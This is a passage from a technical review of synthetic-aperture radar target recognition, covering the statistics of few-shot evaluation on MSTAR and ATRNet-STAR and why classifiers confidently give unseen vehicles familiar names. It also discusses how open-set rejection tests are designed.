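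$$h=1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{h\sqrt R}{1.96}=\frac{1.5\times\sqrt{250}}{1.96}\approx 12\text{ points}.$$

If the runs follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall between about 42% and 89%, and about one in ten scores below 50%, which is worse than guessing. A user has only one support set, so this spread describes the user's risk better than the narrow interval around the average does.

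Very little of the spread comes from the size of the test set. Two MSTAR classes have about 485 test chips in total, and sampling error with that many chips would produce a spread of only 2 points. The rest must come mostly from the choice of vehicles and examples.

The 10-way 1-shot result has an interval of only ±0.3 points, which implies a spread of about 2.4 points. Every 10-way run uses the same ten vehicles, and the effects of lucky and unlucky examples partly cancel out across them. Using more examples also reduces the spread, which falls to about 1.6 points in the 2-way test with 25 examples per class.

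Most studies use far fewer draws. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination* averages results over 20 draws, and *SARATR-X* over 10. The table shows the margins of error that different numbers of draws would give for Inkawhich's two spreads. For 10 and 20 draws, the multipliers are 2.26 and 2.09 instead of 1.96, because a spread estimated from few runs is uncertain.

| Number of draws | 2-way 1-shot | 10-way 1-shot |
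|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±8.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| 20 | ±5.7 points | ±1.1 points |
| 250 | ±1.5 points | ±0.3 points |

Ten draws may therefore be enough for a 10-way test, but they are too few for a 2-way test with one example. *SARATR-X*'s results show signs of this noise. In a 4-way test on vehicles with altered equipment, accuracy falls from 84.2% with four examples per class to 78.3% with five. An extra example should not lower accuracy by 6 points. For a difference that large to fall within two standard errors, accuracy would have to vary by about 7 points between draws.

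Comparing methods on the same support sets reduces the noise, because an unlucky draw then hurts both. If each method has a spread of 12 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a spread of

$$\sqrt{12^2+12^2-2\times0.8\times12\times12}\approx 7.6\text{ points},$$

compared with 17 points for independent draws. This is as good as using about five times as many draws.

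Repeated draws measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples. All 250 of Inkawhich's runs use the same ten physical vehicles and, judging by his description, the same pretrained network. Pretraining the network again, or using a different T-72, could move the average outside the interval.

### Few examples at a new angle

Inkawhich also trained on images at 17 degrees and tested at 30. The table gives the scores of his SimCLR model with its basic classifier.

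| Test | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way, tested at 15° | 83.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| 2-way, tested at 30° | 78.8% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| 10-way, tested at 15° | 59.2% | 75.2% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| 4-way, tested at 30° | 65.2% | 74.2% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

In the 5-example column, the 4-way score at the new angle is higher than the 10-way score at the familiar one only because there are fewer classes. The 2-way rows allow a better comparison, but it is still imperfect because only four MSTAR vehicles have images at 30 degrees, so the vehicle pairs differ between the angles.

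The new angle raises the 2-way error rate by a quarter with five examples, from 17.0% to 21.2%, and more than triples it with 25, from 2.6% to 9.3%. When examples are very scarce, most errors come from the scarcity. Adding examples removes most of those errors but leaves the ones caused by the angle, so more images from 17 degrees are a poor way to compensate for a change of angle.

With 25 examples, DKTS-N also loses its lead over SimCLR at the new angle. It scores 96.2% to SimCLR's 90.6% on ten vehicles at 15 degrees, but 78.9% to SimCLR's 82.0% on four vehicles at 30 degrees. With five examples at 30 degrees, DKTS-N is still about 2 points ahead.

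Other methods have since reported higher scores under extended conditions. These are 4-way results with one example per class, where guessing would get 25%:

| Method | Steeper angle | Different equipment | Different version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKTS-N | 61.9% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Azimuth-aware method | 71.1% | 86.1% | 66.6% |
| SARATR-X | 93.4% | 65.0% | 65.3% |

*SARATR-X* lists its 65.0% on different equipment as the best one-example result, but its comparison omits the azimuth-aware method, which had reached 86.1% the year before. Neither method is better under all three conditions. With ten draws and one example per class, the 1-point difference on vehicle versions is too small to show which method is better there.

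SARATR-X's score at the steeper angle is hard to reconcile with a later test. *SARATR-X* gives 93.4% with one example per class and 98.9% with five. In 2025 Inkawhich fully fine-tuned the model on the whole training set at 17 degrees, and it reached 94.1% on the same change of angle. Training on five examples per class should not give a higher score than training on several hundred. The images may have been prepared differently in the two tests, or the original model may have learned from unlabelled images at 30 degrees. Until someone explains the difference, the 98.9% is weak evidence that a few examples are enough to handle a change of angle.

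### Ten to 500 examples on ATRNet-STAR

Inkawhich's 2025 study moved the few-shot test to the 40 vehicles of ATRNet-STAR. He drew 10 to 500 labelled chips per class from the SOC-40 training set, saved ten random draws for each number of chips, and used the same draws for every model. He always tested on the full SOC-40 test set.

He compared four of the models from his changed-condition tests: DINOv2, SARATR-X, p1 and p3. Only p3's pretraining data included ATRNet-STAR images, which were the SOC-40 training chips without their labels.

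He adapted each model in three ways:

- **Nearest neighbour** gives each test chip the class of the support chip with the most similar features. It involves no training.
- **A small head** trains a two-layer classifier on the features and leaves the pretrained network fixed. It has about 1.2 million weights.
- **LoRA**, or low-rank adaptation, trains the same head and also makes a limited change to the network. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $W$ stays fixed and $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices that the training adjusts.

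LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. A matrix of 768 by 768 weights has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 3, the setting Inkawhich used, $B$ has three columns and $A$ has three rows, which makes 4,608 weights to train. For DINOv2, LoRA trains about 110,000 weights in addition to those of the small head, while full fine-tuning trains all 86 million.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten draws. Guessing would get 2.5%.

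| Model | Adaptation | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | nearest neighbour | 8.7 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| DINOv2 | small head | 12.2 | 17.5 | 22.6 | 29.6 | 40.0 | 48.6 |
| DINOv2 | LoRA | 14.8 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 61.5 | 82.7 | 91.8 |
| SARATR-X | nearest neighbour | 8.1 | 11.4 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 37.4 |
| SARATR-X | small head | 12.0 | 18.8 | 25.5 | 33.9 | 47.5 | 58.7 |
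| SARATR-X | LoRA | 13.2 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 52.1 | 75.4 | 88.2 |
| p1 | nearest neighbour | 19.9 | 27.2 | 34.0 | 42.4 | 55.2 | 66.0 |
| p1 | small head | 21.6 | 31.1 | 39.4 | 49.0 | 62.3 | 72.5 |
| p1 | LoRA | 22.1 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 90.1 |
| p3 | nearest neighbour | 44.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 81.1 | 88.5 |
| p3 | small head | 51.2 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 93.2 |
| p3 | LoRA | 51.7 | 65.4 | 74.3 | 82.7 | 91.6 | 96.1 |

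These scores are far below those on MSTAR. With ten examples per class, the best model without ATRNet-STAR pretraining gets 22.1%, whereas Inkawhich's much smaller 2023 model got about 75% on MSTAR's ten vehicles. The test here has four times as many classes, which explains part of the difference. The images within each class also vary much more. The radar used four depression angles, two bands and four polarizations. That makes 32 combinations before counting azimuths and scenes, so ten examples can't include even one image of each.

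The value of pretraining can be measured in labels saved. With LoRA, p1 reaches 22.1% from ten examples per class. DINOv2 would need about 19 to match that, estimated by interpolating between its scores, so the extra radar pretraining saves about nine labelled chips per class. Unlabelled images from the same collection save many more. p3 reaches 51.7% from ten examples per class, and DINOv2 would need more than 70 to do as well.

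Inkawhich classes p3's few-shot results as semi-supervised because p3's pretraining excluded the test chips. But for nearly every test chip, the pretraining data included another chip from the same look, so the results show how well p3 performs with new labels on largely familiar views.

The random SOC-40 split also favours larger support sets for every model. Each class has about 1,700 chips in the training pool. If the split and the draws treated every chip independently, the chance that the support set contained a near-copy of a given test chip would be about 1% with ten examples per class, 12% with 100 and 50% with 500. Some of the improvement from 100 to 500 examples may come from these near-copies. The 10-example scores are almost unaffected, so they are more trustworthy than the 99% that several models reach with the full training set.

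The closest result from 2026 is Shaya's experiment on depression angles, which used 230 chips per class, including those held back for validation. That is few for this dataset, but it is not a few-shot test in the usual sense. Networks with all their chips at one depression angle were 83% to 89% accurate on held-back chips from that angle, while networks with the same number spread over three angles were 71% to 77% accurate on chips from those three. Inkawhich's models, except p3, scored 75% to 83% with LoRA and 250 examples spread over all four angles. The number of examples a recognizer needs therefore depends on how many conditions the examples have to cover, so a value of K means little unless those conditions are also reported.

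### Why the best model depends on the adaptation method

With 100 examples per class and a nearest-neighbour classifier, p1 scores 42.4% and DINOv2 16.6%. With LoRA, DINOv2 scores slightly higher than p1, at 61.5% to 60.5%.

Nearest neighbour tests the pretrained features as they are. It works only if chips of the same vehicle already have similar features, and DINOv2 learned from photographs, so its training did not require it to group radar images by vehicle. A small head can reweight the features, but it can't recover information that the network has discarded. LoRA changes the network itself, so it can correct features that suit radar badly. At 100 examples, going from the small head to LoRA raises DINOv2 by 32 points and p1 by only 12, because p1's radar pretraining had already made much of the correction.

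The correction requires labels. With ten examples per class, LoRA adds less than 3 points to DINOv2's score, and p1 stays well ahead. DINOv2 catches up at around 100 examples, though its 1-point lead there may be chance, since Inkawhich doesn't give the spread over the ten draws. At 250 examples, DINOv2 leads by 3 points.

SARATR-X's results show that the pretraining method matters as well as the images. The model learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and Inkawhich notes that networks trained this way are known to do poorly when their features stay fixed. Reconstruction requires detailed information about an image but, unlike DINOv2's training, doesn't require two views of one object to have similar features, which would suit nearest neighbour. With nearest neighbour, SARATR-X averaged 43.2% and p1 averaged 61.6%. When Inkawhich instead fully fine-tuned each model on all the labels,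 SARATR-X averaged 75.1% over ten radar tests and p1 averaged 74.4%.

Full fine-tuning is risky with very few examples, because a network with tens of millions of weights can memorize the support set. *SARATR-X* found that accuracy with five examples per class began to fall when training adjusted too many of the network's layers. Inkawhich left full fine-tuning out of his few-shot comparison, so his results don't show how many examples it would need to overtake LoRA.

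The training settings may also have affected the ranking. In his tests with all the labels, Inkawhich used the same learning rate and 100 passes through the training data for every model. If he kept these settings for the few-shot tests, a run with ten examples per class made only a fiftieth as many updates to the model as a run with 500, and some of LoRA's weakness with ten examples could come from stopping too early. SARATR-X, which came last with LoRA, might rank higher with a learning rate chosen for it. A fair comparison would need settings chosen separately for each model, using vehicles that are not in the test.

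## Why a recognizer gives an unseen object a familiar name

A closed-set classifier can only output the name of a known class, so it misnames every object from an unseen class. Safaei, VS and colleagues write in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) that existing target recognizers are built on the assumption that the classes are the same in training and in use, and that this limits their value in the field.

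A network's confidence often drops somewhat on unfamiliar objects, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will. If it always dropped, the wrong name would do less harm because the user could ignore it.

### Confidence compares only the known classes

The usual measure of confidence is the largest softmax share. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_k}$ gives

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{-(s_k-s_j)}},$$

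so the share depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a chip of a known vehicle gets scores of 6, 2 and 1. The first class leads by 4 and 5, and its share is 97.6%. An unfamiliar vehicle might match all three classes badly and get scores of 1.5, −2 and −2.5. The first class now leads by 3.5 and 4, so its share is still 95.4%. The winning score has fallen by three quarters and the confidence by about 2 percentage points.

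Training doesn't directly correct this, because it adjusts the network using the same shares. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, note that adding a constant to every score leaves the training error unchanged. In their networks, small starting weights and a steady pull towards zero kept the scores roughly centred, so the size of the winning score still carried some information that the softmax discards.

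A softmax share is best read as a conditional probability, the chance that the object is a particular listed vehicle if it is one of the listed vehicles at all. For an unlisted vehicle, that condition is false. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits, and that confusing the two leads to rejecting known objects and accepting new ones. Photographs that show several known objects make a network uncertain although nothing in them is new. Networks were no more uncertain about striped textures, which were not among the training classes, than about ordinary known images. The researchers tested 14 networks with softmax confidence and similar measures. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the networks also accepted, on average,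 more than 60% of images from outside the known classes.

Radar networks have the same weakness. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained A-ConvNet, a small radar network, on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested it on all ten. The paper concludes that the largest softmax share does not reliably separate the five known vehicles from the five unseen ones, and warns that good results with one set of unseen vehicles may not carry over to another.

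### Labels that extend far beyond the training data

A classifier with a linear last layer divides the whole space of possible features among its classes. Every point gets a name, including points far from any training example. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave this problem a formal measure, which they called open space risk. Let $f(x)$ be 1 wherever the classifier gives the name of a certain class and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space, which is far from the known data, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains the open space with that name and all the training examples of the class. The risk is

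$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

the fraction of the territory carrying the name that has no training data near it.

This fraction can be large even in a simple case. Suppose a classifier uses two features and separates tanks from trucks with a straight line. All the tanks in its training set lie in a circle of radius 1 on one side of the line. Within a larger circle of radius 10, centred on the line, the classifier labels half the area "tank". That half has an area of about 157, and the circle of training tanks covers about 3 of it, so the open space risk is 98%. The risk approaches 100% as the larger circle grows.

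Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs. It calls a raccoon a dog because the raccoon falls on the dogs' side and no other boundary limits how far that label extends. Their own classifier adds a second, parallel boundary, which reduces the half-space to a slab. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, note that the slab still doesn't enclose the known class.

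Adding a confidence threshold doesn't necessarily enclose the region a classifier assigns to a class. In many classifiers, confidence is lowest near the boundary between two classes and rises with distance from it, so the most remote points get the most confident labels. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on softmax confidence helped somewhat but did not meet the formal definition of open set recognition.

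#### Why confidence can rise with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a common type of neural network. A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible images into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the pixels.

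Take an image $x$ and multiply every pixel value by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are only finitely many regions, the image eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for that region. Unless two classes have identical $v_k$, the lead of the top class almost always grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax share approaches 100%. With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, the share is 73% at $\alpha=2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$.

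The theorem covers inputs whose values can grow without limit, but the pixels of a stored image have a maximum value. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

The theorem probably explains little of what happens in Shaya's radar experiments. The proof does not cover ConvNeXt, because ConvNeXt has smoother units than ReLUs and normalizes its features before the last layer. Shaya also stretched the contrast of every chip to a fixed range, which cancels any overall brightening.

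Measurements on ordinary images are more relevant. Hein and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and recorded their average confidence on others:

| Training images | Test images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | New digits | 99.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 82.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Smoothed noise | 46.3% |
| Ten classes of photographs | New photographs of the same classes | 94.9% |
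| Ten classes of photographs | House numbers | 80.0% |
| Ten classes of photographs | Photographs of other classes | 76.4% |
| Ten classes of photographs | Smoothed noise | 82.5% |

Average confidence fell in every case, but not enough to separate known classes from unseen ones. At a threshold that 95% of photographs of known classes passed, 71.5% of photographs of other classes also passed. The digit network was more confident about letters than about clothing, even though letters are much closer to its training data. Distance from the training data therefore can't fully explain the high confidence. An unseen object shown to a vehicle recognizer is likely to be another vehicle, which resembles the known ones.

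### Features that miss what is new

Training rewards a network for features that separate the known classes. A network that only has to tell a howitzer from a truck might use only the vehicle's length and the position of its brightest echo. A new vehicle could then differ from the howitzer in many visible ways and still produce nearly the same features, so no later calculation on those features could reliably tell the two apart.

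Li and colleagues demonstrated this overlap with a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it produced for dogs largely coincided with those for cats. The researchers then scored each image by the distance between its features and those of the nearest known class. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen known image is closer to its nearest known class than a randomly chosen unseen image is, was 53.7%, compared with 50% for chance.

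*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to mistake new classes for very similar known ones with high confidence. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) found a related effect when it measured uncertainty differently, by slightly altering the network's weights and checking how much its answers varied. The uncertainties of known and unknown classes overlapped when the classes themselves overlapped.

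#### How much information about novelty remains

To measure how well the features separate known classes from unseen ones, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of images from both, then tested it on further images of both kinds. A recognizer normally has no examples of the unseen classes to train on. Even with them, the classifier made errors on difficult datasets, and with features from the largest DINOv2 model its AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, but they measured it only for a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might extract more information from the features.

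Methods without access to the unseen images did considerably worse than this classifier, which had access to them. Much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the distinction. When the researchers used the unseen images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of one common distance measure rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unseen images made the measure worse at detecting others. A network can therefore contain useful information about an unseen object that nobody can locate without examples of that object.

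*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports the same gap on other benchmarks, but also shows that some failures come from the test. One benchmark listed a class from the network's training data as unseen. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

#### Training on images from one sensor

A radar recognizer usually trains on images from a single sensor, which may narrow its features further. Anything that all the training images share, such as the radar's typical noise, doesn't help to separate the classes, so training does little to make the network represent it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that a network retains none of this shared information if it compresses its input as much as possible while still predicting the labels, though the paper acknowledges that full compression may not occur in practice.

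Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured the effect on eight datasets that each came from a single setting, such as satellite images or microscope images of tissue. They calculated the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions along which the features vary. Their network produces 2,048 features per image, but when it was trained on satellite images, those features varied along only about eight directions. On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of training classes.

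Images from other settings still produced some signal in the suppressed directions. In 28 of 30 runs on those six datasets, this signal was stronger than that of the training classes, but it was usually too weak for standard distance measures to detect. Pretraining on varied images didn't prevent the narrowing, because ordinary training on a single setting reduced the number of directions again.

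None of the eight datasets contains radar images, but MSTAR fits the description because all its images were taken by one radar over grassland. Yang and colleagues also tested DINOv2. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it wrongly accepted only 1.1% of images from other settings but 81.2% of images of unseen classes from the same setting. An unfamiliar vehicle imaged by the same radar resembles the second case, so broad pretraining alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

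More images of the known classes may not help either. Li and colleagues tested a method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's weights, using aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the number of training images grew, this uncertainty shrank and the network became worse at detecting unseen classes.

### Missing familiarity instead of novelty

Networks do detect some unseen objects. To explain these successes, Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis, under which a novel object lowers the winning score mainly because it lacks features the network learned in training, and the network doesn't detect that the object's other parts are new. For example, a tank detector might respond to a turret, a gun barrel and tracks. An unfamiliar truck would get a low "tank" score because it lacks those parts, and its unusual cargo bed would have no effect.

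This account fits the features measured in a network trained on six classes of photographs. Images of those classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images of four unseen classes strongly activated only about 6. The unseen images also tended to lie near the centre of the feature space, between the clusters of known classes. Hein and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerns inputs far from the training data.

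Weaker features usually lower the softmax confidence as well. If there are no offsets and every feature shrinks to a quarter of its strength, the scores 6, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the top share falls from 97.6% to 60.4%. In the earlier example, the top score was also 1.5, but the share stayed at 95.4% because the object still had features that counted strongly against the other two classes. An unseen vehicle can therefore get a familiar name with high confidence if it looks very unlike the other known classes.

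#### The blurring experiment

Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis more directly by blurring objects. They trained a network on photographs of eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others. In a copy of each known image, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. Any feature that became weaker must have depended at least partly on the object. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the drop in score when the network processed an unseen object.

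In the image with the lowest winning score, object features that count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 points of the drop. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for another 1.1 points. All other features together contributed less than 0.2. Across all 857 unseen images, the features in favour of the class explained nearly all the variation in how novel an image appeared.

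Some unseen objects activated these features more strongly than the average known object did, so to this network they were better examples of the known class than its average member. No method that detects unseen objects by their lack of familiar features would catch them.

#### Predictions from the hypothesis

The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested:

- **The winning score should work better than overall distance**, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. In five tests, the winning score reached AUROCs of 73% to 88%, while a distance measure that used every feature reached 45% to 63%.
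- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** With sharp images of known objects, the AUROC was 67.1%. When the researchers blurred the known objects, it fell to 54.0%.
- **Training on additional classes should help**, because it produces more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten known ones raised the AUROC for a further ten unseen classes from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The distance result is the weakest support for the hypothesis. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation: the distance measure may do badly because irrelevant features obscure a real sign of novelty. Both explanations could apply, since the hypothesis is about what the winning score responds to and allows the features to contain other information.

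The blurring result is relevant to radar because buildings and trees often hide part of a vehicle. A known tank with half its bright points missing could look unfamiliar. A new vehicle could also go unnoticed if something familiar appears beside it, a problem Dietterich and Guyer warn about for photographs that contain both a known and a novel object. In radar, a familiar patch of ground might have the same effect, since clutter that the recognizer learned to associate with the T-72 could raise the T-72 score of any vehicle there.

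### When only some vehicles have images at an angle

A recognizer can also fail to name a vehicle on its list if it has trained on other vehicles at the current viewing angle but not on that one. Shaya calls this the partial-library effect. A correct answer is still possible because the recognizer has trained on the vehicle at other angles.

Shaya trained networks on two depression angles and tested them at one of the two. He divided the 40 ATRNet-STAR vehicles into four groups of ten and ran the experiment once for each group. In each run, the vehicles in one group had 230 training chips each, all at the angle not used for testing. The other 30 vehicles, the library classes, had 115 chips at each angle. He compared these networks with the single-angle networks from his angle-gap experiment, which were trained without images of any vehicle at the test angle. The ten vehicles with no chips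 at the test angle therefore had the same amount of training data in both cases.

| Training angle of the missing vehicles | Test angle | Their accuracy when no vehicle has images at the test angle | Their accuracy when the other 30 do | Accuracy on the other 30 | Missing vehicles' chips named as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
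| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At a 45-degree gap, adding images of other vehicles at the test angle lowered accuracy on the missing vehicles from 22.4% to 9.0%. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.1% across the runs, depending on which vehicles were missing.

Shaya compares the 89.5% in the last row with 75%, the share of answers that would go to the 30 library classes if the network guessed evenly among all 40. This comparison understates the network's bias toward library classes because it includes correct answers. The network identified 9.0% of the chips correctly and assigned 89.5% to library classes, leaving 1.5% for the other nine missing vehicles. About 98% of its errors therefore went to library classes, compared with 77% if the errors were spread evenly over the 39 wrong classes.

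If all 40 vehicles were equally common at 60 degrees, the partial library would raise overall accuracy from 22.4% to about 54%. The extra images are worth having, but a user who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that ten vehicles had become much harder to recognize.

#### The proposed mechanism

Shaya suggests that the network learns to treat the appearance of an angle as a clue to the class. Every 60-degree chip in training showed one of the 30 library vehicles. For a missing vehicle $k$, the training data therefore imply

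$$P(k\mid 60^\circ)=0.$$

A network that recognized the angle perfectly and followed the training data exactly would never give a 60-degree chip the name of a missing vehicle. At the first angle, the training data instead favor the missing vehicles, because each has twice as many chips there as each library vehicle.

This would explain why the effect is small between 30 and 45 degrees. Images at those angles look alike, so the network is less able to use the angle as a clue.

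Resemblance between vehicles could produce the same results. A bus seen from 60 degrees may look more like another bus at 60 degrees than like itself at 15. The missing vehicles' chips would then go mainly to similar library vehicles, whereas they would probably spread more widely if the recognizer relied on angle alone. Shaya reports how many chips went to library classes but not which classes, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

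The same situation can easily arise in practice. Only four of the ten usual MSTAR vehicles have images at 30 and 45 degrees, so a network trained on all the available angles would have a partial library. A recognizer would also have one if its user added an eleventh vehicle from a few images taken on one pass.

#### Names, confidence and a possible warning

Shaya writes that a gap in the library produces a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. The experiment supports the claim of misidentification but not of confidence, because it reports only accuracies and the names the networks assigned. The networks had no "unknown" output, so the absence of that answer isn't a finding. High confidence is plausible given how softmax works, but confidence may have been lower for these names than for correct ones. Comparing the softmax shares for missing and library vehicles at the test angle would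 show whether it was, without further training.

Shaya proposes a safeguard that relies on the collection angle, which is always known, rather than on confidence. The system would calculate how far the current angle is from the nearest training angle of each candidate class, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. How well this works depends on which classes count as candidates. Checking only the class that the network names would miss the 89.5% of chips in the last test that were labeled as library vehicles, since those vehicles have training images at that same angle. Checking all 40 classes would send every 60-degree image to the analyst, including those of the 30 vehicles that the network recognizes fairly well.

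## Testing whether unseen classes are rejected

The usual way to test rejection is to leave some classes of a labelled dataset out of training and then test the recognizer on all the classes together.

### Three groups of classes

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, divide the vehicles of the extended SAMPLE dataset into three groups:

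| Group | Role in training | Correct answer in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mission targets (10 classes) | examples with names | the vehicle's name |
| In-library confusers (3 classes) | examples of what to reject, without names | "unknown" |
| Out-of-library confusers (all other classes) | none | "unknown" |

In general image recognition, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the corresponding groups known known, known unknown and unknown unknown classes.

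In-library confusers can't also be used to test rejection, because the network may learn only what those particular objects look like. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) trained ordinary networks to tell one image dataset from another in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. The networks were almost perfect on those two datasets, but their average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, against 50% for guessing. The first version of OpenOOD, a benchmark for photographs, had this flaw because some classes that networks could train on as unknowns were also in the test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) separated the two sets of classes in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

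Flynn and colleagues' test set may not fully separate seen from unseen confusers either. They define it as every measured image not used for training, which includes leftover images of the in-library confusers. Their best AUROC of 95.2% may therefore reflect both vehicles that the networks were trained to reject and vehicles absent from training. Scoring the two groups separately would show how well the networks reject unseen vehicles.

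The tester also has to check that the supposed unknowns belong to none of the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 474 photographs that earlier annotators had placed outside the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, and found that 197 of them (42%) showed an object from one of those classes. Such errors can make a recognizer's measured rate of false acceptance too high. If a recognizer accepts 95% of known objects and 10% of unknown ones, and a tenth of the supposed unknowns are in fact known, the measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5% instead of 10%.

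Mislabelling is unlikely within MSTAR because its makers recorded which vehicle they were imaging. When the unknown classes come from another dataset, they may overlap with the known ones. In 2023, Inkawhich used simulated vehicles as unknowns for MSTAR, but first removed the simulated bulldozer and tank because MSTAR already has a bulldozer and two tanks.

### Rotating the held-out classes

The score depends on which classes the tester holds out. A network trained on the BTR-60 will probably reject a bulldozer more reliably than a BTR-70. Early MSTAR tests used one fixed set of held-out classes. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes a test with the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as targets and only two confusers, the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1 howitzer.

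Safaei and colleagues used visible and infrared images of eight vehicles, with five treated as known and three as unknown. They averaged results over three random splits, with three training runs for each. The standard deviation of the AUROC reached 10 points for some methods, which suggests how much the choice of unknown classes can matter. If that spread came entirely from the splits, the average of three would still have a standard error of about 6 points. Eight vehicles allow 56 such splits. Five splits are standard in research on photographs, according to Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*.

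Inkawhich drew a new set of three held-out MSTAR vehicles for each of his 250 runs. That many random draws would cover about 105 of the 120 ways to choose three vehicles from ten. For ATRNet-STAR, a tester could hold out ten of the 40 vehicles at a time, as Shaya did in his partial-library experiment, so that each vehicle is unknown once. The worst split's result is worth reporting along with the average, because a user can't choose which unfamiliar vehicle appears.

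Rotating which classes are held out matters more than the number of test images. Three held-out MSTAR vehicles have roughly 730 test chips, which gives a margin of error of at most 3.6 points, but those chips show only three objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues' final set is slightly smaller, at 655 photographs, but covers 522 classes, so it provides much better evidence about unknown objects in general.

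Some methods also rotate classes during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, chose six MSTAR vehicles as known and four as unknown. Each training task treated four of the six as known and the other two as unknown, which teaches the network to reject classes outside the current list. Rotating classes in training doesn't replace rotating the four unknown vehicles in the final test, and Wang and colleagues describe only one choice of those four.

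### From similar vehicles to plain noise

Unknowns range from vehicles much like the known ones to images with no object at all. Inkawhich tested six sets of unknowns: held-out MSTAR vehicles, simulated vehicles on three kinds of ground, handwritten digits and random noise. With 25 examples per class and extra training to reject ship images, his model had an AUROC of 84.0% on the held-out vehicles and 99.5% on noise. The average over all six sets was 92.9%, which is far too high an estimate for a user who expects unfamiliar vehicles.

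Easy unknowns make a rejection method look better than it is, because they differ so much from the known objects that nearly any sign of oddness is enough to reject them. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the effect on photographs, using one strong network and choosing the best of 21 rejection methods for each set of unknowns. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known objects, the network also accepted 1.2% of plant photographs, 16.9% of a carefully checked general set and 65.0% of their own set. Their set consists of ImageNet photographs that the original annotators had wrongly put in a known class, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. Because people had already mislabelled these objects, they are harder than typical unknowns, and 65% is closer to a worst case than to an average.

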